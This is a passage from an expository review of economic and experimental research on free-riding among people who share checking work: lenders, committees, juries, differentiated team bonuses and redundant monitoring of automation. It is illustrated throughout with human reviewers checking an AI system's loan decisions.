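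A player in a large group has good reason to make less effort. If each colleague is 95% likely to be careful, a reviewer with one colleague has a 95% chance that their own care won't be wasted. With 14 colleagues, the chance that all of them are careful is only 49%. Players in these experiments usually can't talk to one another. Reviewers at a bank can agree on a standard, but they would still have to trust one another to keep to it.

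Best shot produces extreme free-riding in practice as well as in theory. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) had 126 students play 14 rounds in changing pairs, buying units at 10 cents each. Acting alone, one member of each pair would do best to buy nine units and the other eight.

Under best shot, the member who would buy nine moved first, and the theory predicts that they buy nothing and leave the other to buy eight. In the last five rounds, 61% of pairs did this. The prediction is the same under total effort with the same order of play, but only 17% of pairs followed it. When both members chose at the same time under total effort, only 1% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, in which one member buys nine and the other none. On average, the two members bought about the same number.

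Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the players could have shared the work. Under total effort they can, so a player left with all of it may feel unfairly treated and refuse. Under best shot, a smaller contribution from the other player would be useless, so the players have no sensible way to share. This suggests that two reviewers who search the same file may divide the work more evenly than Varian's model predicts. They won't necessarily catch more errors, because the groups in the experiment reached similar average levels, between 6.6 and 7.3 units, under all three arrangements in the last five rounds.

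Extra effort can leave people worse off under best shot. In an experiment by Karakostas, one member of each team divided the team's payoff and could reward those who had contributed. People contributed much more under both total effort and best shot, but team profits rose only under total effort. Under best shot, the members failed to coordinate, and those who weren't dividing the money ended up worse off. Under weakest link, giving one member this power had no effect. A head reviewer who divided the team's bonus might therefore make people who search a file independently work harder, but under best shot a rota would serve the bank better.

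## Lenders, legislative committees and juries that share the work of checking

The loan reviewers discussed so far all wanted to avoid a penalty set by the bank. Other overseers have different stakes. For example, two lenders to the same company each want as much of its profit as they can get, and a juror's opinion matters only if enough other jurors share it. These differences can make free-riding worse, but they can also give people reasons to check too much.

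### Two lenders and one borrower

Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, model two lenders who each put up half the money for a project. Only the entrepreneur who runs it learns its profit, θ, and could hide some of it. Each lender asks for a payment and also decides how closely to monitor, for instance by hiring lawyers or auditors. If they monitor with intensities p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, they recover a share of the profit equal to

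q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂,

and divide it equally. The same formula gives total scrutiny when two independent reviewers catch errors with probabilities p₁ and p₂.

Each lender offers the entrepreneur a choice between a large payment with light monitoring and a smaller payment with heavier monitoring. Entrepreneurs with high profits lose the most from monitoring, so they choose to pay more. The lenders therefore do the most monitoring on entrepreneurs who claim to have had a bad year.

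Suppose first that the two lenders merge. Closer monitoring of borrowers who report a profit of θ makes reporting θ less attractive to anyone with a higher profit. This deterrence is worth h(θ) to the merged lender, where h(θ) is the probability that profit is above θ divided by the probability density at θ.

Separate lenders have a reason to monitor more than this. If the first lender accepts a smaller payment in return for heavier monitoring, the entrepreneur has less left to protect and so chooses the same trade with the second. The first lender gains partly at the second's expense. When the two share a monitor and split its cost, they therefore monitor too much.

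Free-riding pulls the other way when neither lender can see how closely the other monitors. Each pays for its own monitoring but gets only half of what it recovers. Let s be the amount by which the second lender's monitoring rises when the first lender's rises by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1. Leaving aside duplicated work, one more unit is worth

h(θ) + s × h(θ) − (1 − s) × θ/2

to the first lender. The middle term is the gain from extra monitoring that the other lender pays for. The last is the recovered profit that goes to the other lender, less what the first lender gets back because the entrepreneur pays the other less. Monitoring falls below the merged lender's level when the last term is larger than the middle one.

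Suppose, for example, that profits range from $20,000 to $100,000, low profits are more common, and h(θ) is half the gap between θ and $100,000. At a profit of $40,000, one more percentage point of monitoring is worth $300 to a merged lender. It is worth $350 to a separate lender if s is a half, so the separate lender monitors more, but only $225 if s is a quarter. At a profit of $80,000, the same increase would gain a merged lender $100 but lose a separate lender $50 even if s is a half, so the separate lender wouldn't monitor at all.

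The value of s depends on what each lender expects of the other, so the model has a range of equilibria. In every one, the lenders stop monitoring above some level of profit and accept a fixed payment, much like an ordinary loan repayment. Khalil and colleagues prove that, if h falls by no more than 50 cents for each extra dollar of profit, there are equilibria in which the lenders monitor less than a merged lender would at every level of profit. Under the same condition, there is no equilibrium in which they monitor more at every level.

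In this model, monitoring only decides who gets a fixed profit, so society loses nothing when there is less of it. At the loan desk, less monitoring would let real mistakes through. The AI also doesn't choose how closely people watch it, so one reviewer can't use it to get more work out of another. This makes s effectively zero, and only the free-riding remains.

Two regulators may behave differently from two lenders. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, study a firm that can inflate its costs and keep the difference. Monitoring reduces the gain from inflating costs, so it becomes cheaper for the firm to meet a tight cost target. Each regulator counts that as an extra benefit of its own monitoring. In the paper's main example, this extra benefit outweighs free-riding, so regulators who act separately monitor more than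 those who coordinate. They also set looser cost targets, and the firm puts less effort into cutting costs.

### Committees that learn each other's findings

Overseers can check too little even when they agree on what they want. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative committees that both want a government agency to carry out a project cheaply. Only the agency knows how much of the cost it could avoid. Either committee can pay C for an audit, which reveals this amount with probability π, and both committees learn the result. The committee that pays also gets a private benefit Z, such as publicity for exposing waste.

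If knowing the answer is worth G to each committee, the first audit is worth X = πG to each. A second helps only if the first fails, so it is worth Y = π(1 − π)G. Each committee counts only its own gain, so it will pay for a first audit if C is below X + Z, although the two together would gain from one whenever C is below 2X + Z. The same is true of a second audit, with Y in place of X.

A bank's lending and compliance departments could face this problem if both relied on the same AI system. Suppose knowing about the system's flaws is worth $100,000 to each department, an audit succeeds 80% of the time, and the department that pays for it gets credit worth $10,000.

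| Cost of an audit | Audits the departments pay for | Audits that would be best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below $26,000 | 2 | 2 |
| $26,000 to $42,000 | 1 | 2 |
| $42,000 to $90,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $90,000 to $170,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Above $170,000 | 0 | 0 |

Oversight is too low in two ranges of cost. If audits succeed no more than half the time, the ranges join into one, from Y + Z to 2X + Z. Gailmard assumes that the committees always settle on the equilibrium best for them jointly, so confusion about which committee should audit doesn't explain the low oversight.

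More reliable audits widen the range of costs at which oversight is too low, because more of the benefit goes to the committee that didn't pay. They can also leave both committees worse off. Suppose two departments can each pay $30,000 for an audit. If an audit succeeds 72% of the time, both departments pay for one, and the chance of finding the flaws is 92%. If the success rate rises to 73%, a second audit is no longer worth its cost to the department that would pay for it, so only one goes ahead and the chance of finding the flaws falls to 73%. The departments' joint gain falls from about $144,000 to $126,000, and doesn't recover until audits succeed about 82% of the time. Similarly, a bank could catch fewer AI errors after giving its reviewers a slightly better tool for spotting them.

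Giving auditors more private credit helps. If an audit cost $100,000, neither department in the example would pay for one, but another $15,000 of credit would change that. Lowering the cost of an audit can also help, and Gailmard suggests this may be a reason why the US Congress expanded its committee staff in 1946. Creating specialised oversight committees is less promising. In the model, the more of a committee's work is oversight, the more of its benefits go to others, and the wider the range of costs at which it does too little.

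### Managers who monitor the same workers

A second overseer also adds to the wage bill. Liang, Rajan and Ray (2016), in *Performance monitoring by managerial teams*, model a firm that pays both workers and managers according to a noisy measure of the workers' output. Managers can't raise output, but careful monitoring makes the measure more accurate and everyone's pay less risky. Each manager dislikes risk and so has some reason to monitor, but does less when the others do more.

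At a given bonus rate, identical managers supply the same total effort regardless of their number, as under Varian's total-effort rule. But the firm must compensate each manager for the risk in their pay, so it offers lower bonus rates as it adds managers. The firm does best with one manager. With a fixed workforce, moving from one to two lowers total monitoring by at least 18%.

The answer changes if each manager rates the workers separately. When the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the second rating is worth exactly what it costs, so profit stays the same. Profit rises only if the errors tend to cancel, with one manager usually too generous when the other is too harsh. If both tend to be wrong in the same direction, the second manager lowers profit. The exact break-even point depends on the model's assumptions about pay and risk. Still, this test is stricter than the usual argument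 for a second reviewer, which requires only independent errors and ignores the reviewer's pay. Liang and colleagues add that a second manager may also be worthwhile if the firm can split the workers into groups and have each manager watch one.

### Why a larger jury can be less accurate

The case for large juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as a group grows, if each member votes independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. Three jurors who are each right 75% of the time reach the right verdict 84% of the time. Kaushik Mukhopadhaya objected in 2003 that following a trial takes effort, and that each juror's effort benefits them all. He used this to answer American judges who had argued that juries of six were inferior to juries of twelve.

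Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, restate and rework the model. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. An attentive juror loses c in utility and forms an opinion that is right with probability q. The jury follows the majority of these opinions and tosses a coin if they are tied. Every juror gains 1 from a correct verdict.

In this model, a second opinion leaves accuracy at q because it either agrees with the first or creates a tie. A third raises accuracy from 75% to 84% when q is 0.75, a gain of about 0.09. If the effort of following the trial is equivalent to a 0.1 loss in accuracy, a juror who knows that two others are following it will therefore ignore it. When all jurors use the same strategy, each decides at random whether to follow the trial, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

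The result also depends on what happens when nobody pays attention. Mukhopadhaya assumed that the jurors then gain nothing, as if the verdict were always wrong. Bag and colleagues think a coin toss is more plausible. With q at 0.75 and c at 0.1, their formulas give these chances of a correct verdict:

| Jurors | An inattentive jury is always wrong | An inattentive jury tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
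| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% |
| 12 | 74% | 69% |

The coin toss makes inattention less dangerous, so jurors are less attentive, and a jury of one is the most accurate. Under Mukhopadhaya's assumption, the best jury size is three. The loan desk is closer to his assumption, because an AI error always stands if nobody examines it.

But three of the twelve jurors could act as they would on a jury of three, while the other nine ignored the trial. Bag and colleagues show that this is also an equilibrium in the example, because none of the nine would gain enough by paying attention. A jury of twelve can then be right 78% of the time, and adding more inattentive jurors does no harm. The inattentive jurors prefer this to the equilibrium in which all twelve share the burden, but the attentive ones don't, so there is no obvious reason to expect one over the other.

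When Bag and colleagues also subtract the burden of attention from the value of the verdict, they find that one juror is best under either assumption. But they value a correct verdict at only 1 in total, the same as a single juror's own stake. If a wrongful conviction matters far more than a few days of jurors' attention, accuracy should count for much more.

### Secret ballots and discussion

Jurors in Brazil vote without discussing the case, so none of them can copy a colleague who listened, but they can still be tempted to stop listening. *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2016) models jurors who learn the truth for certain if they listen and guess if they don't. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the others split evenly, which is less likely on a larger jury. When the cost of listening is 0.1, a juror listens 77% of the time on a jury of three and only 8%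 of the time on a jury of fifteen.

Guha (2017), in *Should Jurors Deliberate?*, compares this with a jury that talks first. One attentive juror can then inform all the others, and the verdict is correct with probability

1 − ½ × (2c)^(n/(n−1)).

This is the volunteer's dilemma again, except that a jury with no volunteer still guesses correctly half the time. With c at 0.1, the chances of a correct verdict are:

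| Jurors | Secret vote | Discussion first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 15 | 62.4% | 91.1% |

Discussion makes free-riding more tempting, but it also spreads what the attentive jurors know. The temptation to free-ride has the stronger effect on very small juries if the disutility of paying attention is at most 0.13, and the spread of information has the stronger effect on larger ones.

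The secret ballot also has a much better equilibrium, in which a bare majority always listens and the rest never do, so the verdict is always right. Each listener keeps listening because the verdict would otherwise depend on somebody's guess. If the effort of listening is set at 0.1, however, this works only for juries of up to five. On a larger jury, at least one guesser is too likely to be right for listening to be worth the effort.

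An inattentive reviewer at the loan desk will probably approve whatever the AI decided, so assuming that such reviewers guess correctly half the time is too optimistic. Guha's 2016 paper considers inattentive jurors who are wrong 80% of the time. Juries of seven or more then have two equilibria in which all jurors behave alike. In one, jurors are very attentive, and accuracy falls from 94% with seven jurors to 86% with fifteen. In the other, they are much less attentive, and accuracy rises only from 6% to 14% over the same range. Whether members disapprove of slacking may determine which equilibrium a group settles into, and would then affect accuracy far more than the group's size does.

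### An experiment with jars and coloured balls

In *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2015) tested these ideas on 406 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 25 rounds, the computer formed new groups of 3, 7 or 13 and secretly gave each group a red jar or a blue one. Members could pay to draw a ball, whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time. Everyone then had to vote on the jar's colour without talking. If the majority was right, each member earned 100 points.

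A draw cost 8 points in the main comparison. The theory predicts that everyone in a group of three will pay for one, and that nobody in a larger group will.

| Group size | Members who paid, predicted | Members who paid, actual | Correct decisions, predicted | Correct decisions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |

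Members paid for draws slightly less often in larger groups, but the decline was not statistically significant. Larger groups made better decisions because they had more draws to combine. Net of the cost of draws, members earned about 60 points a round in groups of three and 72 in groups of thirteen.

One person who always paid to draw a ball would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the groups of three. But the experiment had no groups of one, and some people deciding alone might also have failed to pay, even though the draw would have been well worth its cost to them.

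Free-riding was much clearer when the ball always matched the jar. The share who paid then fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, close to the predicted 83% and 45%. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, but this difference was only weakly significant. Participants may have found it easier to see that one draw was enough when a single draw identified the jar with certainty. If so, free-riding may be more common among reviewers who trust one another's checks completely than among those who know that everyone misses things.

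Bhattacharya and colleagues considered why so many members of large groups paid for uncertain information. Some may have ignored the group and decided as if they were alone. When a draw cost 8 points, 28% of those in groups of thirteen bought one in every round. But ignoring the group can't explain why people in groups of three paid too seldom. A model of noisy choice, like the one that fitted the volunteer's dilemma experiments, can account for both results, and allowing for dislike of risk improves the fit slightly. People paid almost as often in the last twelve rounds as in the first thirteen, so experience made little difference.

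### Putting the AI's decision to a vote

Separate stakes and leaked findings affect how much a reviewer gains from catching an error, and a voting rule affects whether the catch changes the decision. Suppose the bank has three reviewers and reverses the AI only if at least two of them object. A reviewer's catch then matters only if exactly one colleague also catches the error. If each colleague independently misses 20% of errors, this happens 32% of the time. When a single objection is enough, a catch matters only if both colleagues miss the error, which happens 4% of the time.

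Voting can therefore make reviewers work harder. With the costs and the $100 stake from the first loan example, each of three reviewers reads for about three minutes when one objection is enough, and about six when two are needed. But the bank then ignores any error that only one person catches, so the share of errors that get through rises from 5.5% to 18%, only slightly below the 20% that a lone reviewer would miss.

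Voting, like the weakest-link rule, also has an equilibrium in which nobody reads anything. Its advantage is that one overcautious reviewer can't block a good loan. A bank that worries mainly about missed errors should let a single objection at least send the file back for another look.

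## Unequal rewards for identical reviewers

Under a weakest-link rule or a majority vote, reviewers can all be idle because each expects the others to be idle. The bank could prevent this by raising everyone's bonus until working is worthwhile whatever the others do. Winter (2004), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that offering a large bonus to only some reviewers can be cheaper, even if they are all identical and the bank wants the same work from each.

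In Winter's model, a principal (here, the bank) can see whether the team succeeds but not who works. It promises each member a bonus if the team succeeds. The bank wants the only equilibrium to be one in which everyone works, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the members trusting one another.

### Two reviewers who need each other

Suppose one reviewer checks the applicant's income on every file in a small batch and another checks the valuation of the house. A reviewer who works, at an effort cost of $1, gets their part right every time, and one who doesn't gets it right half the time. The bank audits one file from the batch and pays the bonuses only if both parts are right. The chance of this is 0.25 if neither reviewer works, 0.5 if one does and 1 if both do.

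If the colleague works, a reviewer who also works raises the chance of a bonus from 0.5 to 1, so a $2 bonus is enough to cover the $1 cost of effort. If the colleague is idle, the same effort raises the chance only from 0.25 to 0.5, so the bonus has to be $4.

With bonuses of $2 each, or any equal amount below $4, the reviewers might both work, but they might also both be idle. To rule that out with equal bonuses, the bank has to offer $4 each, or $8 in total. But if it offers $4 to the income reviewer alone, that person will work regardless. The valuation reviewer can see this, no longer has to worry about wasting effort on a batch that will probably fail, and works for $2. The total is then $6. (Each bonus has to be slightly above these amounts, because at exactly $4 or $2 a reviewer may be indifferent.)

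If a third reviewer checks a third part of the file, bonuses of $8, $4 and $2 are enough, while equal bonuses would have to be $8 each. Winter proved that the cheapest scheme gives every member a different reward if and only if returns are increasing, meaning that each extra person who works raises the chance of success by more than the one before.

The reviewer offered $2 could fairly object that the work is the same. Tiny differences between people can also lead to large differences in pay. If the valuation reviewer's effort cost $1.01 instead of $1, the cheapest scheme would still give the income reviewer $4 and the valuation reviewer about half as much, but it would save the bank only two cents compared with giving the valuation reviewer the larger bonus. Winter uses "discrimination" to mean any difference in pay between identical people, but a manager who has to choose someone for the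 larger bonus could choose on the basis of sex or race, which many countries prohibit.

The bank could answer much of this objection by having the reviewers take turns receiving the higher amount. Each would average $3 per batch, and every batch would still have one reviewer on $4 and one on $2.

The firm could also reorganise the work. In *Incentives and discrimination*, Hatakeyama (2025) lets the firm choose both how effort translates into success and how much to pay. The cheapest combination then gives everyone the same bonus, because each person's work adds the same amount to the chance of success.

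At the loan desk, each reviewer could take half the files and check both income and valuation. A randomly audited file would be entirely right 25% of the time if neither reviewer worked, 62.5% if one did and 100% if both did. Each reviewer would add 37.5 percentage points whatever the colleague did, so a bonus of about $2.67 each would be enough. The total of $5.33 is lower than with unequal bonuses, but the bank would lose any benefit from having specialists in income and valuation.

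### When one catch is enough

Winter's argument doesn't apply to reviewers who all look for the same errors. Suppose for simplicity that every file contains an error. Each reviewer who works has a 50% chance of catching it, independently of the others, at a cost of $1 per file. The whole team receives a bonus if anyone catches the error.

| Reviewers | Errors caught if all work | Caught only because of one particular reviewer | Bonus each needs | Total bonuses for a catch | Average payout per file |
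|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | $4 | $8 | $6 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | $8 | $24 | $21 |

Adding a reviewer doubles the bonus each one needs, because it halves the chance that any one person's work decides the outcome. The third reviewer raises the share of errors caught by 12.5 percentage points and the average payout by $15.

Paying one reviewer more doesn't let the bank pay the others less. The higher pay would make that reviewer more certain to work, but reviewers have less reason to work when a colleague is working hard. Hatakeyama proves that when each extra person adds less than the one before, everyone needs a bonus large enough to justify working while all the others work, and this amount is the same for identical reviewers.

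The team bonus is expensive because it rewards people for their colleagues' catches. If the bank could see who caught each error and reward only those people, $2 per catch would be enough however many reviewers there were. The bonuses would still have to be fifty times larger if only 2% of files contained an error, which is one reason to consider individual bonuses for planted errors.

The bank may also not need everyone to work. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, considers a principal who wants a certain total effort X at the lowest cost in bonuses. In a simple one-off version, a person who supplies effort xᵢ needs a bonus of

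c′(xᵢ)/p′(X),

which is the cost of their last bit of effort divided by how much it adds to the chance of success. Equal bonuses are cheapest if the marginal cost of effort rises faster and faster as a person works harder. If it rises more and more slowly, the principal does best to give all the work to one person.

The same is true if each unit of effort is as burdensome as the last. Two reviewers who share the work then each need as large a bonus as one reviewer who does it all, so the bank pays twice as much in bonuses for the same number of catches. This assumes that one person can find everything that two could.

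Yildirim's main model has a result between these two. In it, a team works on a problem until somebody solves it, as reviewers might search for the reason an AI system keeps refusing sound applicants. Each member is tempted to put off work in the hope that a colleague will find the answer first, so the bonus has to make up for this temptation as well as the effort.

The larger a member's share of the team's work, the less that member can gain by waiting for others, so getting still more effort from them can become cheaper. If the burden of effort doesn't rise too steeply, the organisation may spend least by having one highly paid leader who works hard and several followers who do less and each receive the same smaller bonus. This is more likely if the team is small, its members are patient or the organisation badly wants a quick answer.

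Unequal pay can make sense even when efforts are substitutes, because it concentrates the work on one person, who then has less opportunity to free-ride. It doesn't depend on reassuring anyone. The result applies more to open-ended searches than to ordinary loan files, which have deadlines.

### When workers know what a colleague earns

The theory assumes that people care only about their own money and effort, but someone who receives less than an identical colleague may be annoyed enough to stop working. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010) tested unequal rewards in team experiments, which Yildirim cites as support for the prediction that a high reward for one member demotivates the others when efforts are substitutes. But no participant played an employer whose choice of pay a worker might resent.

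In *Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay*, Fischer and Steiger (2009) had 256 students in Jena play a version of Winter's game with an added employer. Most played 15 rounds with changing partners. The employer offered each of two workers 21 or 42 points if the project succeeded. Effort cost 9 points, and the chances of success were the same as in the loan example. A worker offered 42 points would earn more on average by working, whatever the colleague did. A worker offered 21 would benefit from working only if the colleague was at least 71% likely to work. The experimenters paid the average payoff instead of leaving success to chance.

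In some sessions a lottery set the pay instead of the employer. When workers could see each other's pay, those on 21 points worked this often:

| What the colleague received | Employer set the pay | Lottery set the pay |
|---|---|---|
| 21 points | 25% | 72% |
| 42 points | 54% | 62% |

When the employer set the pay, workers on 21 points worked 29% of the time if they couldn't see their colleague's pay, and more than twice as often if they knew the colleague had 42. This supports Winter's reasoning, which requires the worker on low pay to know about the other's high pay. A bank that used unequal bonuses but kept them confidential would lose the benefit.

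Workers on 42 points nearly always worked when pay was public, so their lower-paid colleagues should have worked too. Many did not at first, but they worked more often as the rounds went on. When an employer gave both workers 21 points, effort fell over time. If the two workers chose independently, the average effort rates imply that an employer earned about 28 points per round with unequal pay and 23 with equal low pay.

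The lottery results are less favourable to the theory. Most workers on equal low pay already worked, and having a colleague on high pay made no clear difference. Unequal pay may therefore help mainly when a team would otherwise end up idle.

Fischer and Steiger expected workers to punish an employer who deliberately paid them less than a colleague, but found no clear sign of this. Workers did less when an employer chose their low pay than when a lottery determined it, though the difference was at least as large when the colleague's pay was equally low. The workers seem to have minded the low offer more than the inequality.

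This only partly answers the fairness objection, because the students changed partners every round and the experiment lasted about an hour. Reviewers at a bank may work beside the same better-paid colleague for years and be less tolerant, so rotating the larger bonus among them would be safer.

### How a bigger bonus can reduce effort

Winter's scheme works because one reviewer's determination to work encourages the other. But if one reviewer works before the other, that determination can discourage effort instead. In *Can higher rewards lead to less effort?*, Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014) studied cases where raising both members' pay makes one of them stop working, which they call incentive reversal.

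In one game from *An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games* (Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd, 2019), a team of two produces 50 units if neither member works, 70 if one does and 100 if both do. Working costs each member 1,000 points. One member, the opener, decides first whether to work, and the other, the finisher, sees that choice before deciding.

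With low pay, the opener receives 28 points per unit and the finisher 43. If the opener works, the finisher can add 30 units and earn another 1,290 points, so the finisher works too. If the opener is idle, the finisher's effort adds only 20 units, worth 860 points, so the finisher is also idle. The opener therefore works and ends up with 1,800 points instead of 1,400.

Now suppose pay rises to 31 points per unit for the opener and 60 for the finisher. Adding 20 units is worth 1,200 points to the finisher, who will now work even if the opener doesn't. The opener gets 2,170 points by being idle and only 2,100 by working, so the opener stops working and output falls from 100 units to 70.

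The opener would not work just to add 30 units at either pay level. Working was worthwhile only because it got the finisher to work too, and after the raise the finisher would work anyway. If the two members chose at the same time, neither would work at low pay, and the raise would get the finisher to work, increasing output from 50 units to 70.

According to Jalali and colleagues, Klor and colleagues found incentive reversal when the finisher could see the opener's choice but not when both chose at once. Jalali and colleagues ran the same games with 182 students in Iran and got weaker results. With a visible first choice, the share of openers who worked fell from 54% to under half, while the theory predicts a fall from 100% to zero. Average output barely changed, from 75.3 units to 75.6, because finishers worked more, but total pay rose by 28%.

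Openers also worked less when pay was higher if both members chose at once. The theory does not predict this, so strategic reasoning may not explain the whole decline. The risk that higher pay will reduce effort at a bank is greatest when each reviewer's part matters, the later reviewer can see how much the earlier one did, and the later one gets most of the increase. Giving the larger bonus to whoever starts a file would preserve that reviewer's reason to work.

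### Auditing reviewers in small groups

Winter's bank has to offer large bonuses because it judges all the reviewers by one result. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) ask what a principal should do if it can observe several results, but not one for each person. The principal divides the workers into groups and learns only whether everyone in each group completed their task.

Suppose the bank has four reviewers who check four different parts of each file. As before, effort costs $1, and a reviewer gets their part right every time with effort and half the time without it. The cheapest bonuses that make everyone's effort certain are:

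| How the bank audits the four parts | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | $16, $8, $4, $2 | $30 |
| Three together and one separately | $8, $4, $2 and $2 | $16 |
| Two pairs | $4, $2 and $4, $2 | $12 |
| Each part separately | $2, $2, $2, $2 | $8 |

Halac and colleagues prove that the bank should use as many separate audits as it can afford and make the groups as equal in size as possible. Adding a person to a large group costs more than adding one to a small group, because the bonus has to offset doubts about more colleagues. The arrangement in the last row also removes the inequality in pay, because each reviewer's bonus depends only on their own work and doesn't have to offset any doubts about colleagues.

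If the bank accepted working as one equilibrium among several, it could pay each reviewer $2 under any of these arrangements, and separate audits would save nothing. In this model, separate audits are useful because they ensure that the reviewers don't all settle on the idle equilibrium.

When some people find the work harder than others do, each group should include both kinds of people. Suppose the same effort costs two experienced reviewers $1 each and two trainees $2 each. If the bank pairs the experienced reviewers together and the trainees together, it needs to offer rewards of $4 and $2 to the first pair and $8 and $4 to the second, for a total of $18. If it pairs each experienced reviewer with a trainee, all four reviewers need $4, and the total falls to $16.

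The experienced reviewer's $4 bonus guarantees their effort, so the trainee can count on it. Guaranteeing the trainee's effort instead would be more expensive. The two bonuses happen to be equal, but the experienced reviewer gains more after accounting for effort.

In these groups, each person does a different part of a job, and every part has to be right. The results don't show that two people who look for the same errors should share an audit. If they do share one, and the bank pays them only for joint success, the bank faces the doubling bonuses in the earlier table.

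### Naming one person responsible

Naming one responsible person can be enough when any one reviewer could do the whole job. Li and Schnedler study a harder case, in which the project needs work from at least two people but only one of them is responsible.

In the model, a team member can take charge, start working and ask the others for help. They usually give it, because refusing a committed colleague is unpleasant. Members act in turn and can see what the others have done, so nobody fails to act because of a misunderstanding. The manager sees only whether the project succeeded, and can withhold bonuses or support if it failed.

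Li and Schnedler also assume that the manager doesn't want to punish innocent people. The manager will blame only someone who could have been expected to make the project succeed and whose inaction caused it to fail. Under Holmström's group target, by contrast, everyone loses their pay after a failure.

If the manager makes the whole team responsible, any member could have taken charge. After a failure, the manager can't tell who should have done so, and so blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing. Li and Schnedler call this "reputation free riding", and it occurs even though the manager has enough money to motivate people and the team is able to coordinate.

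Making one person responsible solves the problem only if the manager can't blame anyone else. That person then knows a failure will be their fault, because only they had a reason to take charge, so they ask the others for help. If the manager could still blame the others, naming one person would have no effect, and everyone could again wait for someone else to act. Naming someone is unnecessary if only one member has enough influence to get help from the rest, since everyone already knows who should act.

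A bank that names a lead reviewer for a difficult application should therefore say in advance that it won't penalise the specialists who assist. The lead must also be able to get help from them. In the model, the lead has to share the credit for success with everyone whose work was essential.

Across seven studies with 1,052 participants, *Praise-Many, Blame-Fewer*, by Schein, Jackson and colleagues, found that people frequently spread praise widely after a success and blamed fewer people after a failure. This tendency makes it easier to accept an arrangement in which several reviewers share the credit but the lead reviewer takes all the blame, though it doesn't make the arrangement fair to a lead who did everything they could.

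Such cases don't arise in Li and Schnedler's main model, because it leaves out luck. They note that naming one person can still work when results are partly random, as long as the randomness is limited and the manager is willing to blame someone wrongly now and then. At the loan desk, the lead reviewer would often be blamed wrongly, since even careful reviewers miss some errors. The bank would do better to judge a lead reviewer on a long run of applications than on a single bad loan.

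## Experiments on redundant inspection

In most of the experiments described so far, effort meant giving up money or points. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin instead gave people something to inspect and recorded what they checked and what they missed.

The experiments on redundant inspection looked for social loafing, in which people often work less hard on a shared task than on the same task alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the examples of people who clap more quietly, or pull less hard on a rope, when others join in. People may loaf because they are free-riding, because nobody can tell what they contributed, or because their attention drifts without their noticing. The cause matters to a bank because a larger bonus might sway a reviewer who is saving effort but would do little for one who already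 believes they are looking carefully.

### A simulated chemical plant

In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) gave 46 people three jobs in a simulated chemical plant, including monitoring an automated process. Some worked alone, others believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process, and a third group believed this and also expected feedback on their own monitoring.

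People who had a crewmate and expected no feedback checked the automation less than the other two groups did, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting individual feedback reduced the loafing. But the experiment could not show whether two people would catch more failures than one person, because those working alone already checked almost everything.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted what each pair of participants checked between them. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and watched an automated system diagnose the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings, and had five seconds to start before the chamber disappeared.

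Half the participants worked alone. The experimenters told the other half that they shared the monitoring with the person at the next desk, that a check by either would count for both, and that only the team's performance mattered. The automation made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes, all correct.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| Each member of a pair | 85 |
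| A pair, counting a check by either member | 125 |
| Two people who each checked as often as someone alone (calculated) | 137 |

Each member of a pair made a quarter fewer checks than someone working alone. Pairs still checked 125 diagnoses and left 19 unchecked, while lone operators checked 112 and left 32 unchecked. Because this difference was not statistically significant, Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second person did not make the system more reliable. An experiment with 18 people in each condition is too small to support that conclusion, and the difference would be a useful improvement if it were real.

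The pairs were clearly ahead of people working alone for the first eight minutes. Their lead then almost disappeared, because people working alone checked more as they gained practice and people in pairs checked slightly less. If this trend continued over a full shift, the second person might add nothing. The experiment can't show how many errors would then get through, because the automation never made one.

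The incentive to free-ride explains these results well. The instructions made a partner's check a perfect substitute for one's own, and each participant had two other jobs that nobody else would do. But money was not much of a motive, because participants received €15 or course credit however well they worked. In Cheng's model, where only a penalty makes people check, even someone working alone would have checked nothing, yet they checked 78% of the diagnoses. Some other motive, perhaps a sense of duty or a wish to look competent, made them check, and having a partner weakened it. A bank that takes away a $5,000 bonus after a missed error adds a motive that these experiments did not test.

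### Expecting individual feedback

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on how evaluation affects loafing. Participants monitored an automated system alongside other work. Those who worked with a partner and expected only the team to be judged found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance after the session, they checked the system and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

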